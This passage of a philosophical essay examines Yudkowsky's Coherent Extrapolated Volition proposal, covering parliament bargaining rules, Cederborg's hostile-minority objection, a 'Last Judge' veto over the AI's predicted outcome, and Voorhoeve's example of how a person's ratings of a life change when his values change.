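The parliament may not solve Sobel's remaining problem. A member used to a superhuman life might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky replies in the comments that this reaction may arise because people typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. Because this tendency makes people's choices inconsistent, an extrapolation would have to correct it anyway. His reply is plausible if the member is only reacting to the size of the drop, as healthy people do when they imagine paraplegia. But the correction wouldn't change the mind of a member who had calmly concluded that ordinary lives have little value.

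A parliament also needs a rule for what happens when its members can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a member chosen at random would become dictator. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this rule. Suppose 1 per cent of humanity wants to create a hell for everybody else, and the others value that hell at −100 and the heaven they want at 1. Without a deal, the others' expected result is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to accept a future worth 0, so the hostile minority could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky says that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, himself included, isn't clever enough to carry out CEV.

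An estimate can be useful without being perfect, as Muehlhauser and Williamson say, but there has to be something to estimate. If Carlsmith is right that a person's idealised values are often indeterminate, there may be no correct answer for the AI to approach. Yudkowsky can't avoid this problem by treating CEV purely as a method of estimation, because he also holds that the right thing for a person to do is whatever their extrapolated volition would favour.

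### When we would reject the answer

Yudkowsky expects that even a very good future would horrify us in some way, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. He says even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If people in 1800 could have vetoed the future, they might have prevented changes that we now regard as moral progress. But without a veto, people couldn't stop an extrapolation of human values that had gone wrong.

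Yudkowsky therefore considers appointing a Last Judge, someone chosen for their tolerance, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the AI off, but not steer it towards results they liked, and they should try at most three versions. The judge would face the problem Shemmer raised about advisers, because a yes or no is worth little if the judge can't follow the reasons for the outcome. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world over to wishes he didn't understand, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so.

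As in Agar's body-snatchers example, people's contentment afterwards is a poor test of an outcome. A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagines designing a paradise for dogs and removing their urge to dominate one another. The dogs would probably not complain, although they now want very much to be in charge.

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows how much a person's view of a life can differ before and after his values change. Paul, a struggling artist, rates his present life at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3. If he went to business school and acquired those values, he would rate the banker's life at 1. Choosing between the two ratings raises the same problem as Arneson's pill, and more facts would not solve it because both sets of values could be fully informed.

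Voorhoeve suggests using a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable to measure how well people's lives go. An AI that followed such a list might provide food, safety and medicine to both artists and bankers, and let Paul decide about business school. The list would be less helpful for the DNA offer, because parents who agree that a child's health is good may still disagree about how much DNA they would give up for it.
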